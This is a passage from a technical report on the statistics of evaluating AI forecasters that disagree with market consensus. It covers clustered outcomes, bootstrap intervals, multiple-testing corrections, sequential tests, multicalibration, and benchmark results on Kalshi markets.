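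Adding models doesn't add outcomes either. Lee and colleagues collected 15,000 forecasts by running ten models on the same 150 markets, with and without web search. If all ten models give higher probabilities than the market on the same 40 questions, an evaluator has 40 outcomes for testing those disagreements, not 400. The models may also share mistakes from reading the same articles, but the shared outcomes are reason enough not to count their forecasts separately.

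Benchmarks can link questions by design. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes sets of 1,000 questions, half of which are pairs of other questions. For a pair of market questions, the AI gives probabilities for all four combinations of yes and no, so the same two outcomes resolve four more forecasts.

Links through a hidden event are the most dangerous, because collecting more questions doesn't remove them. Paleka and colleagues imagine a series of questions that all depend on one fair coin, which might stand for a presidential election. If it lands heads, each event has a 2/3 chance of happening, and if it lands tails, a 1/3 chance. Suppose the consensus is always 50% and the AI bets on heads by always giving 2/3. The AI knows nothing about the coin, so its true slope is 0. But half the time the coin lands heads and the measured slope is close to 1. With 1,000 questions,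 the naive standard error would be about 0.1, so the evaluator would be almost certain that the AI was right. The correlation between any two outcomes is 1/9, so by the design effect the 1,000 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and even a million would be equivalent to no more than nine.

### A cluster bootstrap, worked through

The evaluator rarely knows ρ in advance but can estimate its effect from the data with a cluster bootstrap. He draws whole events at random, with replacement, until he has as many as in the original data. An event drawn twice counts twice, with all its questions. He then computes the slope, repeats the process a few thousand times and takes the range of the middle 90% of the slopes.

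Suppose there are 60 disagreements, three for each of 20 events, and the AI gives a probability of 60% and the consensus 40% on all of them. All three questions resolve yes for nine events, and none do for seven. Two events have two questions that resolve yes, and the other two have one. In total, 33 of the 60 questions resolve yes, or 55%, so the slope is (0.55 − 0.40) / 0.20 = 0.75.

If the evaluator treats the questions as independent, the standard error is 0.32 and the 90% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, which excludes 0. If he resamples whole events, the standard error is 0.50 and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.6, which includes 0, so he can't rule out that the AI's disagreements are worthless. The design effect is 2.5, so the 60 questions carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. With only 20 events, even the wider interval is probably slightly too narrow.

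Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend a bootstrap of this kind, or a standard error corrected for clusters, when several markets depend on the same election. The alternative is a statistical model with a separate random shift for each event. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that such a model assumes the same correlation within every cluster. Miller's corrected standard error doesn't require this assumption, so it is safer when some events have near-duplicate questions and others have loosely related ones.

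### Testing many subgroups

An evaluator with enough disagreements overall will want to know whether the AI does better on politics than on sports, or when its forecast is above the market's rather than below it. Each subgroup tested adds another chance of a false positive.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two corrections for multiple testing and applies them to every comparison, including any the user might prefer not to report. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by that number minus one, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it counts as significant.

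With ten subgroups, Holm's first step uses a significance level of 0.5%, which raises the number of 20-point disagreements needed in each subgroup from 39 to 73. The evaluator therefore needs 730 in all. The required sample size also changes when groups overlap or number in the hundreds, as in multicalibration.

Dominus compared 527 entries on ForecastBench with the market price. Only two beat it at the usual significance level: an AI system called Cassi, with a p-value of 0.004, and the median superforecaster, with 0.017. Neither result is significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, which would require a p-value of about 0.0001 for one entry to be significant, or 0.0002 for two. Dominus still considers it fair to report both without correction, because other people had singled them out before he ran the tests. An evaluator can also avoid the correction by naming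 one main hypothesis in advance.

### A passed test of 40 cases

Evaluators often test whether a forecaster is calibrated and report that they found no significant miscalibration. With few disagreements, this says very little.

Suppose an AI gives 70% on each of 40 questions and the market gives 50%. If the AI is calibrated, about 28 of the events should happen, and an exact two-sided test at the 5% level accepts anything from 22 to 33. If the true rate is 60%, the AI and the market are each off by 10 points, but the AI will still pass the test 79% of the time. If the market is exactly right, the AI will pass 32% of the time.

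Showing that an AI is calibrated takes far more cases. If the AI is perfectly calibrated, a test needs about 860 disagreements to have an 80% chance of ruling out errors of more than 5 percentage points in either direction. With 40, it is better to report the slope and its interval without calling the AI calibrated.

### Oversampling and pooling

Li and colleagues drew their 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets, but a backtest can use only markets that resolved after the model's training. Paleka and colleagues point out that this window is shrinking as developers train on more recent data and replace their models sooner. AI-written questions don't add to the supply, because no crowd has forecast them.

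Cost also limits the size of a test. At the $8 that FutureSearch's system charged for the forecast about colds, running it on 10,000 questions would cost $80,000, and nine-tenths of that might be spent on forecasts that agree with the market. Screening the questions first is cheaper. Suppose the evaluator runs a cheap model on all 10,000, and it differs from the market by more than the threshold on 1,000. She then runs the full system on those 1,000 and on a random 500 of the other 9,000, which costs $12,000 plus the screening.

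To estimate anything about the whole set, such as the average Brier score, she has to count each of the 500 questions 18 times, because each stands for 18. This makes the overall average noisier. Disagreements that the cheap model missed also count 18 times. If the full system is far from the market on ten of the 500, those ten represent about 180 disagreements, and a few lucky outcomes among them can move the slope a lot. If the cheap model is a poor guide to the full system, most of the benefit of screening disappears. She should also compute the final gaps from new runs, because a gap that looked large in the screening run was probably inflated by chance.

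A hierarchical model gets more information from the same disagreements. It assumes that the slopes in different categories vary around a common average and pulls each category's estimate towards that average, more strongly when the category has few cases. Suppose the average slope is 0.4 and the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3 across categories. The AI has a measured slope of 1.2 on 20 disagreements about elections, each with a 20-point gap. The standard error is 0.56, so the election data get a weight of 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.56²), or 22%, and the pooled estimate of the election slope is 0.58.

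That is usually a better guess than 1.2, but if the AI really is exceptional on elections, the model's estimate won't show it until more data arrive. The spread of 0.3 is also hard to estimate from only a few categories.

### Tests that can stop early

Questions resolve one at a time, so evaluators may want to check the results as they come in. If they run an ordinary test every month and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5%. Sequential tests account for this repeated checking.

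One kind of test works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets on each disagreement at the market's odds. When the AI gives 60% and the market 40%, the evaluator stakes the money so that it multiplies by 60/40 = 1.5 if the event happens and by 40/60 = 0.67 if it doesn't. If the market is right, these bets are fair, since 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator can reject the market's probabilities at the 5% level as soon as it reaches $20. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses the same rule to test calibration without fixing a sample size in advance.

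Here the money passes $20 once the events that happened outnumber those that didn't by eight. If the AI is right, this takes 40 questions on average, about the same as the 39 in the table. The drawback of flexibility is that the number varies. The test succeeds by the 39th question only about 60% of the time, compared with the planned 80% for the fixed test, and roughly one run in ten takes more than 80 questions.

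The bets also have to match the slope. If the true slope is 0.34, as in the two-signal example, the event happens 47% of the time. The money then tends to shrink if the bets take the AI's forecasts at face value, even though those forecasts contain useful information. An evaluator who expects this slope should bet as if the AI had said 47%. The money then grows, but reaching $20 takes more than 300 questions.

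*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides a way to test whether the AI beats the market. It gives a confidence interval for the average score difference that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results, with no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. The paper applies the method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds scored better, but the interval consistently excluded zero only after about 10,000 games. Two good forecasters rarely differ much in average score, so even a well-designed test needs a lot of data.

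Choe and Ramdas distinguish this test of average performance from an earlier sequential test of whether one forecaster is better at every point in time. Rejecting that earlier hypothesis shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point, which is unsurprising, so the average is more useful for testing disagreements.

The evaluator can bet only on questions where the forecaster disagrees with the consensus. *Bet on Features* (2026) extends betting tests to calibration given chosen features of each case. It covers quantile forecasts, but the size and sign of the gap from the consensus would be natural features for an AI forecaster. Linked questions are still a problem. If one election settles ten questions, ten separate bets can turn $1 into $58 on a single result, so the evaluator should place only one bet per event.

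### Later prices in place of outcomes

Outcomes arrive slowly. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a new model to its leaderboard because Bastani and colleagues found that reliable scores take about that long. Many questions stay open much longer. Karger and colleagues explain that until a market question resolves, the benchmark scores forecasts on it against the previous day's crowd forecast, on the grounds that crowd forecasts tend to get closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches.

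Later prices are also less noisy than outcomes. Suppose the evaluator replaces each outcome with the market price a month after the forecast, and chance moves in the price over that month have a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance of the noise is then 0.0225, compared with 0.25 for outcomes. With 5-point gaps, distinguishing a slope of 1 from a slope of 0 would take 56 disagreements instead of 618.

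This works only if the later price is unbiased. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that scores based on a stand-in for the outcome reflect accuracy if the stand-in is an unbiased estimate of the true probability. The requirement is stricter for disagreements. The later price must be right on average given both the AI's forecast and the earlier price, which means it must reflect whatever the AI knew.

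A market that has only partly caught up makes the AI look worse than it is. If the AI is right and the market moves halfway towards it within a month, the measured slope is 0.5 instead of 1. Detecting a slope of 0.5 takes about 220 disagreements of 5 points, far fewer than 618, but an evaluator who took the 0.5 literally would conclude that the AI was only as good as the market. The problem is severe when the test uses the next day's price. If the AI said 60% and the market moves from 40% to 41%, the AI seems to be wrong by 19 points, though almost nothing has happened. Paleka and colleagues note that an AI can match this standard perfectly by looking up the current crowd forecast, so the method rewards copying the crowd and penalizes the disagreements the test is meant to assess.

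Market prices closer to resolution are better stand-ins for the outcome. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* finds that market prices become more accurate as the event approaches and reflect breaking news faster than AI forecasters do. But waiting for these later prices loses much of the time saved by not waiting for the outcome.

The opposite bias appears if the AI influences the price. Suppose its owner buys contracts in a thin market until the price reaches the AI's forecast. The later price will then match the forecast whether or not the AI was right, and the slope will be 1. Something similar could happen if the forecasts are published and traders follow them, or if other traders use the same model. Keeping the forecasts private and not trading on them until the later price is recorded prevents the first two problems, but other traders could still be using the same model. A slope based on later prices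 can therefore give an early indication, but the evaluator should compute it again from the outcomes once the questions resolve.

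## Checking many groups at once with multicalibration

An evaluator may want an AI's forecasts to be calibrated on several groups of questions, such as those where the AI's forecast is far above the market's, those about elections, and those that close within a week. One question can belong to all three groups, so a correction that improves calibration in one group may worsen it in another. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated in every group on a list at the same time.

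*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to make predictions about people fairer. The paper describes a lender whose model gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. If that figure equals the community's average repayment rate, the model is calibrated there, but the lender turns away members who would repay. Multicalibration requires the forecasts to be calibrated for those members too, if the lender's data can identify them.

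### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Let p be the forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0). A forecaster is multicalibrated to within α on a list of groups if, for every group g on the list and every probability v,

|average of (y − v) over the questions in g with p = v| ≤ α.

Within each group, about 70% of the events to which the forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen, and likewise for every other probability. If the list has one group for each value of the consensus, this is the same as being calibrated given the consensus.

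Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement. It asks only that the average forecast in each group match the share of events that happen:

|average of (y − p) over the questions in g| ≤ α.

The AI in the two-signal example is multiaccurate on its 380 large disagreements, taken as one group, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel. But within that group, events it gives a 70% chance happen only 37% of the time, so it is far from multicalibrated.

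*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies a compromise that requires calibration over all questions together but only correct averages within each group. The AI in the example also passes this test, because it is calibrated overall. It fails once the evaluator splits the disagreements by direction, because its forecasts then average 70% in a group where 37% of events happen. The weaker test can therefore catch the same error if the groups are well chosen.

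### Putting the consensus on the list

The evaluator must be able to tell whether a question belongs to a group before the question resolves. Standard lists of groups use features such as the topic or the time left until a question closes (its horizon). The disagreement set can't be built from these features, because it depends on the gap between the AI's forecast and the consensus. The evaluator therefore has to record the consensus as a feature of each question, even if the AI never saw it.

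Suppose half the questions in the example are about politics and half are about economics, and the evidence is equally good in both. The AI's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time in each topic, so it is multicalibrated by topic even though it is off by 33 points on every large disagreement with the consensus.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be correct, and multicalibrated the estimates by topic. For computer-security questions with estimates of 70–80%, the estimates averaged 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. They then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers. The average estimate was about 76% in both groups, but only 50.0% of the answers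 were correct when the reasoning had considered several, compared with 90.6% of the other 53.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proves that a group's calibration error can remain even when forecasts pass every test based on the available features, if those features don't identify the group. Adding a label for the group reduces its error to within the method's tolerance.

A reasonable list for an AI forecaster might look like this:

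| Feature | Groups | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | More than 20 points above the consensus, 10–20 above, within 10, 10–20 below, more than 20 below | 5 |
| Consensus level | Under 30%, 30–70%, over 70% | 3 |
| Topic | Politics, economics, technology, sports, other | 5 |
| Horizon | Under a week, a week to three months, longer | 3 |
| Liquidity | Heavily traded, thinly traded | 2 |
| Intersections | Each of the two largest-gap groups combined with each consensus level, topic, horizon and liquidity | 26 |

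Counting the full set of questions as a group brings the total to 45. Topic belongs on the list because political prices are unusually compressed, and liquidity belongs because an AI may add much more to a thin market than to a busy one. Some intersections will be nearly empty. For example, an AI can be 20 points above a consensus of over 70% only if it forecasts more than 90%.

Adding groups doesn't always help. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, for methods that always make the most valuable correction first, an extra group can lower the final Brier score only if it reveals errors that the existing groups miss. Either correcting the forecasts in that group is more valuable at some step than any correction based on the existing groups, or the forecasts in that group are still miscalibrated at the end. A gap group is likely to meet this condition when the crowd has information the AI lacks,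 but a group based on the length of the question's title probably won't.

Group membership has to stay fixed. Correcting a forecast changes its gap from the consensus, so the evaluator should define the gap groups from the original forecasts and keep those labels throughout. Groups also can't depend on outcomes. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) note in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that collecting the cases an imperfect forecaster got wrong nearly always produces a group on which it fails.

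### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm for making a forecaster multicalibrated. Their version starts by giving every case 50%, but it can also start from an existing set of forecasts:

1. Divide the probabilities from 0 to 1 into narrow ranges.
2. For each group and each range, collect the questions in that group whose current forecasts fall in that range. Call this a cell. Skip it if it is too small.
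3. Compare the cell's average forecast with the share of its events that happened.
4. If they differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every forecast in the cell. Set any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.
5. Repeat until no cell needs correcting, then replace the forecasts in each range with their average.

Correcting one group can spoil another that overlaps with it, so it isn't obvious that the process ever stops. It does, for the same reason that reconciliation does: every correction lowers the Brier score. Suppose a cell has n of the N questions and its outcomes exceed its forecasts by δ on average. Adding δ to each forecast lowers the sum of squared errors by

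Σ(y − p)² − Σ(y − p − δ)² = 2δ × nδ − nδ² = nδ²,

so the Brier score falls by (n/N) × δ². Setting forecasts below 0 to 0, or above 1 to 1, only brings them closer to the outcomes. If the algorithm ignores cells with under 2% of the questions and misses of under 5 points, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.02 × 0.05² = 0.00005. An AI that starts at 0.21 can then need at most 4,200 corrections, because the score can't go below zero.

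In the two-signal example, it takes four. The three groups are the questions where the AI is well above the crowd, those where it is well below, and all 1,000 questions. Since the AI gives only two different forecasts, each can be its own range.

| Step | Group | Forecast | Questions | Share that happened | New forecast | AI's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | | 0.210 |
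| 1 | AI well above | 70% | 190 | 37% | 37% | 0.189 |
| 2 | AI well below | 30% | 190 | 63% | 63% | 0.168 |
| 3 | All questions | 70% | 310 | 90% | 90% | 0.155 |
| 4 | All questions | 30% | 310 | 10% | 10% | 0.143 |

The first two corrections change the AI's forecasts exactly as reconciliation did, making the AI partially defer to the crowd. They also leave the AI miscalibrated overall. Of the 500 questions where it originally gave 70%, only the 310 on which the crowd gave 80% still have that forecast, and 90% of those events happen. Steps 3 and 4, which reconciliation leaves out, fix this by moving the AI's forecasts past the crowd's, from 70% to 90% and from 30% to 10%. The final score is 0.143, the same as for the price-aware AI described earlier.

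To correct future forecasts, the evaluator needs the steps as well as the final numbers. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original pseudocode does not save the steps. The evaluator can fix this by saving each correction in a list and applying the corrections to new forecasts in the same order. In the example, the order matters because step 3 must not change the forecasts that step 1 has already moved.

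The algorithm also reuses the same outcomes, so it can fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by restricting its access to the data. The algorithm submits its current average for a cell and receives either a signal that the average is close enough or a slightly noisy estimate of the true rate.

### How much data the groups need

In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' guarantee, the amount of data needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 45 groups to 450 raises it by about 60%. The size of the smallest group matters more, since halving it nearly triples the data needed. Adding intersections of groups therefore greatly increases the data needed, mainly because the intersections are small.

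Reducing the error also takes many more cases. For ordinary calibration, halving it takes about four times as many. For multicalibration, the original algorithm's guarantee required 128 times as many, when measured by expected calibration error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that eight times is enough and that no method can do better in general. The first methods to achieve this chose some of their forecasts at random, but *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that this isn't necessary. Calibrated multiaccuracy requires a smaller increase. Lu and colleagues show that halving its error takes about 5.7 times as many cases with randomized forecasts and at most about 6.3 times as many without them.

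These figures omit logarithmic factors and describe the worst case, which arises only when the list of groups grows with the required accuracy. For a short, fixed list, the factor stays at four. For example, three yes-or-no groups divide the questions into at most eight cells, and the evaluator can use the average outcome in each.

The guarantee can also be weak or absent for small groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt a small share of each group from their definition because their algorithm skips cells that are too small to estimate. Fedorova and colleagues let the average squared calibration error in a group be as large as α divided by the group's share of all cases. With α at 0.001, a group with half the questions can be off by about 4.5 percentage points, but a group with 2% of them can be off by about 22. If the disagreement set is 2% of the questions, an AI can count as multicalibrated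 despite an error that large on the forecasts the evaluator cares about. A report of multicalibration should therefore give the number of questions and the remaining error for each gap group.

Replacing a cell's old forecast with the observed rate helps on new questions only if the old forecast was off by more than the observed rate's standard error. If the true rate is near 50%, that standard error is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of questions in the cell. The old forecast must therefore be off by more than 10 points with 25 questions, or more than 5 points with 100.

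The algorithm also makes the problem worse by searching for the cells that look wrong. With 45 groups and ten ranges, there are up to 450 cells. If all 450 had enough questions to test, about 22 would fail a test at the 5% level even if the AI were perfectly calibrated.

One remedy is to make smaller corrections where data are scarce. In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) fit a separate correction for each group but pull it towards a single correction fitted to all the data. They also find the groups by clustering similar cases, since multicalibration can miss groups that nobody thought to list. Across six tabular datasets and several image and text benchmarks, their method's Brier scores matched or improved on those of strong single corrections.

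With 1,000 questions and 100 disagreements, an evaluator might have 50 cases in each direction, enough for one rough correction each way. Splitting each 50 into five topics would leave about ten cases per topic, so most of the 26 intersections in the table are useful only with many thousands of questions.

### When the other forecaster is a person

A person reading an AI's forecast usually has her own opinion, which can play the same role as the consensus. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) studied what properties an AI's stated confidence needs for such a person to use it well. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act when either her own confidence or the AI's goes up. Under this assumption, they prove that she can be unable to make the best decisions even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

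For example, suppose a doctor has either low or high confidence that a treatment will work, and an AI gives 40% or 60%. Each combination occurs equally often, and the treatment works at these rates:

| | AI gives 40% | AI gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence low | 10% | 60% |
| Doctor's confidence high | 70% | 60% |

The AI is calibrated, since the success rates in its two columns average 40% and 60%, matching its predictions. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the treatment works 35% of the time on average when her confidence is low and 65% when it is high. But when her confidence is high, the treatment works more often if the AI gives the lower number. If the treatment is worth its side effects only when the chance of success is above 65%, she should treat these patients when the AI predicts 40% but not when it predicts 60%, a rule she would be unlikely to guess.

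Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI aligned with a person if the event never becomes less likely as either one's confidence rises. They prove that with an aligned AI, there is always an optimal policy that a rational person could follow, and that multicalibration is sufficient for alignment if the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. This is because if events the AI gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time however confident the person is, and the same holds for its other forecasts, then a higher number from the AI always means a higher chance. The AI's forecast has to take the person's opinion into account, so someone has to record that opinion before the AI makes its forecast.

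Alignment is easier to achieve than multicalibration. In the two-signal example, the AI and the crowd are already aligned, because the event becomes more likely whenever either forecast rises. A person in the crowd's position could learn to use the AI's raw forecasts, though not by taking them at face value.

The paper also looked at 15,063 predictions that 471 people made with AI help on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognizing cities and guessing incomes. On average, people raised their confidence when the AI's was higher, whatever they had thought before. They did better with the AI's help than alone on all four tasks, but they beat the AI only at recognizing cities, where alignment was best. This is weak evidence that alignment was the cause, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many ways.

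Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later tested this directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, where 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. The player then saw a calibrated AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. The researchers controlled alignment by biasing which cards people saw.

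Researchers multicalibrated the version of the AI with the worst alignment on players' own confidence, using data from 302 other participants. The maximum alignment error, the largest drop in the chance of red when neither the player's confidence nor the AI's went down, fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Players' final guesses matched the best possible guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was decisive when the player's first guess was already the best one (an evidence ratio above 100) but weak when it wasn't (2.59).

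The gain is small. In versions of the game that started with better alignment, players whose first guess was wrong ended up with the best guess at least 15 points more often. Those players had also seen different cards, so the comparison isn't exact. The researchers expect larger gains from more data or finer ranges, which seems plausible because multicalibration removed less than half of the maximum error.

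### Whether it beats ordinary recalibration

Ordinary recalibration uses the same mapping from original to corrected probabilities for all forecasts. It is simpler than multicalibration and needs less data, so adding groups is justified only if it improves on ordinary recalibration.

The early evidence was mixed. Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. On tables of data about people, such as incomes and loans, the algorithms didn't significantly improve simple neural networks, which were already fairly well calibrated in each group. On image and language data, the original multicalibration algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six cases, but isotonic regression, an ordinary recalibration method, was sometimes better. On a set of online comments, isotonic regression lowered the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.032, compared with 0.043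 for the original algorithm. On product reviews, the original algorithm did better, with an error of 0.047 compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression, though the model's accuracy fell by about 2 points.

Results from 2025 also depend on the method. In one census test in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), isotonic regression lowered multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, raised it to 0.41. *MCGrad* (2025) presents a multicalibration method that itself finds groups from the features. The method improved expected calibration error for 86.0% of more than 120 models on a company's internal platform, and improved log loss, another strictly proper score, for 88.7%.

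The 2026 results for language models are more favourable. Fedorova and colleagues predicted whether answers from the language model Qwen3-8B were correct on four sets of exam and trivia questions. They compared ordinary recalibration with groups based on topic, on features of the model's written reasoning, and on both. These are the Brier scores on new answers:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
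|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary recalibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary recalibration accounts for 65% to 86% of the total improvement, but the groups still add a substantial amount. The reasoning groups did better than the topic groups on three of the four sets.

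*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* found a similar benefit for AI judges, which are language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Multicalibration left smaller errors than ordinary recalibration in all 14 cases. Labelling the groups explicitly reduced the errors further, as expected from the theory. The results were much better with more data. The error that remained from the order of the two answers was 2.8% on a dataset of 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on one with 709, although measures of this kind are also biased upwards in small samples.

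The case for multicalibration is probably stronger for disagreements with a consensus than Hansen and colleagues' results suggest. They mostly defined groups by features that the models could already use, so good training had removed many of the errors. A price-blind AI couldn't learn from the price, and relabelling its forecasts can't make up for that. But a typical disagreement set is smaller than the smallest of these datasets. An evaluator should therefore start with ordinary recalibration, add the two large-gap groups, and keep the extra corrections only if they improve the Brier score on new questions.

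### What the AI itself knows

One objection is that a corrected forecaster no longer shows how good the AI's own evidence is. Its forecast of 37% combines that evidence with the crowd's, so its good record may be due mostly to the crowd.

Multicalibration can make an AI with no information look skilled. Suppose an AI picks 70% or 30% by tossing a coin, which gives it a Brier score of 0.29 in the two-signal setting. If the evaluator multicalibrates it using the crowd's two forecasts as groups, each of its forecasts becomes the crowd's forecast, and its score falls to 0.16. That is better than the real AI's score of 0.21 before correction, even though the coin tosses contain no information about the outcome.

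The right comparison is with the crowd's own forecasts after the same kind of correction. The crowd in the example is already calibrated, so its score stays at 0.16. The real AI gets 0.143 after correction, and the difference of 0.017 is what its evidence adds. The size of each correction is informative as well. When the crowd says 20%, the coin-tossing AI's 70% becomes 20%, while the real AI's becomes 37%. The 17 points that remain are what its disagreement is worth. (Weights from a regression on the two forecasts measure much the same thing.)

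The evaluator should therefore keep both the raw forecasts, to measure the AI's slope and compare it with other AIs, and the corrected ones, to make decisions. The corrections need testing on new questions because they were fitted to the old ones, and a new version of the AI needs new corrections.

On a question with no market or crowd forecast, there is no gap to correct for. If the AI in the example gives 70% on such a question, and the question is like the others, the best estimate is still 70%. It would be wrong to lower it to 37%, because that correction applies only when a well-informed crowd has said 20%.

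## What benchmarks report when AI forecasters and markets diverge

Most benchmarks compare AI forecasters with markets by their average scores. Lee and colleagues come closest to testing disagreements, reporting how one model did when its forecast was more than 20 percentage points from the market price. The model did very well when the market price was near the middle of the range and badly when it was close to 0% or 100%.

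### Large gaps on Kalshi

In the study, ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets between October 2025 and January 2026 without seeing the market prices. There were 30 markets each on politics, sports, the economy, science and technology, and finance. Each market had five snapshots, from just after it opened to just before it closed. The 303 strong disagreements mentioned earlier came from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, which was released in late 2025.

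| Market price | Disagreements | AI won | 95% interval, independent | 95% interval, repeats allowed for | AI's Brier score compared with the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 68 | 80.9% | 70–89% | 62–92% | 48% lower |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 52 | 65.4% | 52–77% | 44–82% | 17% lower |
| 10–30% or 70–90% | 102 | not reported | | | |
| Under 10% or over 90% | 81 | 19.8% | 13–30% | 9–37% | 72% higher |

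Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the ones in the table were calculated for this report. The first set treats every forecast as a separate event. The second allows for repeated snapshots of the same market, using the design effect of 2.6 from the earlier example of three snapshots per market.

They don't define a win either, but it could mean that the AI's forecast was closer to the outcome than the market's, or that a bet on the AI's side would have paid. Both definitions give the same result. If the AI gives 60% and the market 40%, for example, the AI wins by either definition if the event happens. In general, the AI wins when the event happens after it gave a higher probability than the market, or doesn't happen after it gave a lower one.

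A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the price of the side the AI favoured. On near-even markets, that price was between 40% and 60%, so a win rate of 81% is much higher than the prices implied. Even the lower end of the wider interval, 62%, is above that price range.

The AI's 65.4% win rate in the next tier is ambiguous. If the price is 35% and the AI gives 10%, the AI wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which has a 65% chance at that price. If the AI gives 60% instead, the price implies that it wins only 35% of the time. The win rate could therefore match what the prices implied or far exceed it. The Brier scores suggest that the AI had a modest advantage.

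**Near-even markets.** The scores also put a lower limit on the slope. If every price was exactly 50%, the market's Brier score was 0.25 and the AI's was 48% lower, so the score edge was 0.119. No forecast can be more than 50 points from 50%, so the average squared gap was at most 0.25. By the identity between edge and slope, the slope was then at least 0.74, above the 0.5 at which the AI and the market are equally good.

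To be calibrated on these markets, the AI would need to have given its side an average probability of about 81%, but Lee and colleagues don't report its average forecast.

The wins could also come from knowing that most things people open markets about don't happen. Of the 150 markets, 73% resolved no. If the near-even ones did so at the same rate, an AI that gave all of them 25% would have won 73% of its disagreements, which is inside both intervals. Knowing this base rate is real knowledge, but it isn't insight into particular events, and a serious market should have priced it in already.

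Some of these prices may have been based on very little trading. The study's minimum of $5,000 in trading applies to a market's whole life, but the first snapshot comes when only 1% of that life has passed. Claude's Brier score was 17% lower than the market's at the first snapshot and 83% higher at the last. The wins may therefore come largely from young markets where few people had traded, but Lee and colleagues don't break down the 68 cases by date.

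When the market price was under 10% or over 90%, an AI forecast more than 20 points away from it could only be higher than the market's on the less likely outcome. That outcome, which the market priced below 10%, occurred in 16 of 81 cases.

This is a poor record for the AI, and the market didn't do well either. Suppose the market price for each of these outcomes was 5%. About four should then have happened, but 16 did. The market's Brier score would be 0.181, and the AI's would be 72% higher, at 0.311. An AI that gave the same forecast every time would get that score with a forecast of 59%. With the market at 5%, the AI at roughly 59%, and the outcomes happening 20% of the time, the slope is about 0.27. It changes little if the typical price was 3% or 8% instead.

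On these figures, the AI was right about which way the market price was off, but its forecasts overshot by far more than the market's error. Someone who moved about a quarter of the way from the price to the AI's forecast would have done better than someone who used either one alone.

The market's error could still be bad luck, because one upset can count up to five times and the 16 wins could come from as few as four markets. If the questions were independent and the prices were right, 16 or more wins would happen less than 1% of the time, even with every price at 10%. The wider interval starts at 9%, which is just low enough for the prices to have been right.

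Results are missing for the largest group of disagreements, the 102 at prices of 10–30% or 70–90%, but they probably weren't good. Over all its forecasts in that tier, including those near the price, Claude's Brier score was 19% higher (worse) than the market's. In each of the other three tiers, whichever of the two did better over the whole tier also did better on the disagreements.

Web search may also have leaked answers to the AI, since Lee and colleagues relied on date filters, which often let later pages through. Leaks could have produced some of the wins on near-even markets. But they can't have been common on near-certain markets, because an AI that had seen the answers wouldn't have lost four-fifths of its disagreements there.

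The other nine models have no separate results for disagreements. Across all their forecasts, seven of the ten models beat the market on questions it priced as near-even, and all ten lost to it on questions it priced as near-certain.

### Small gaps when the AI sees the price

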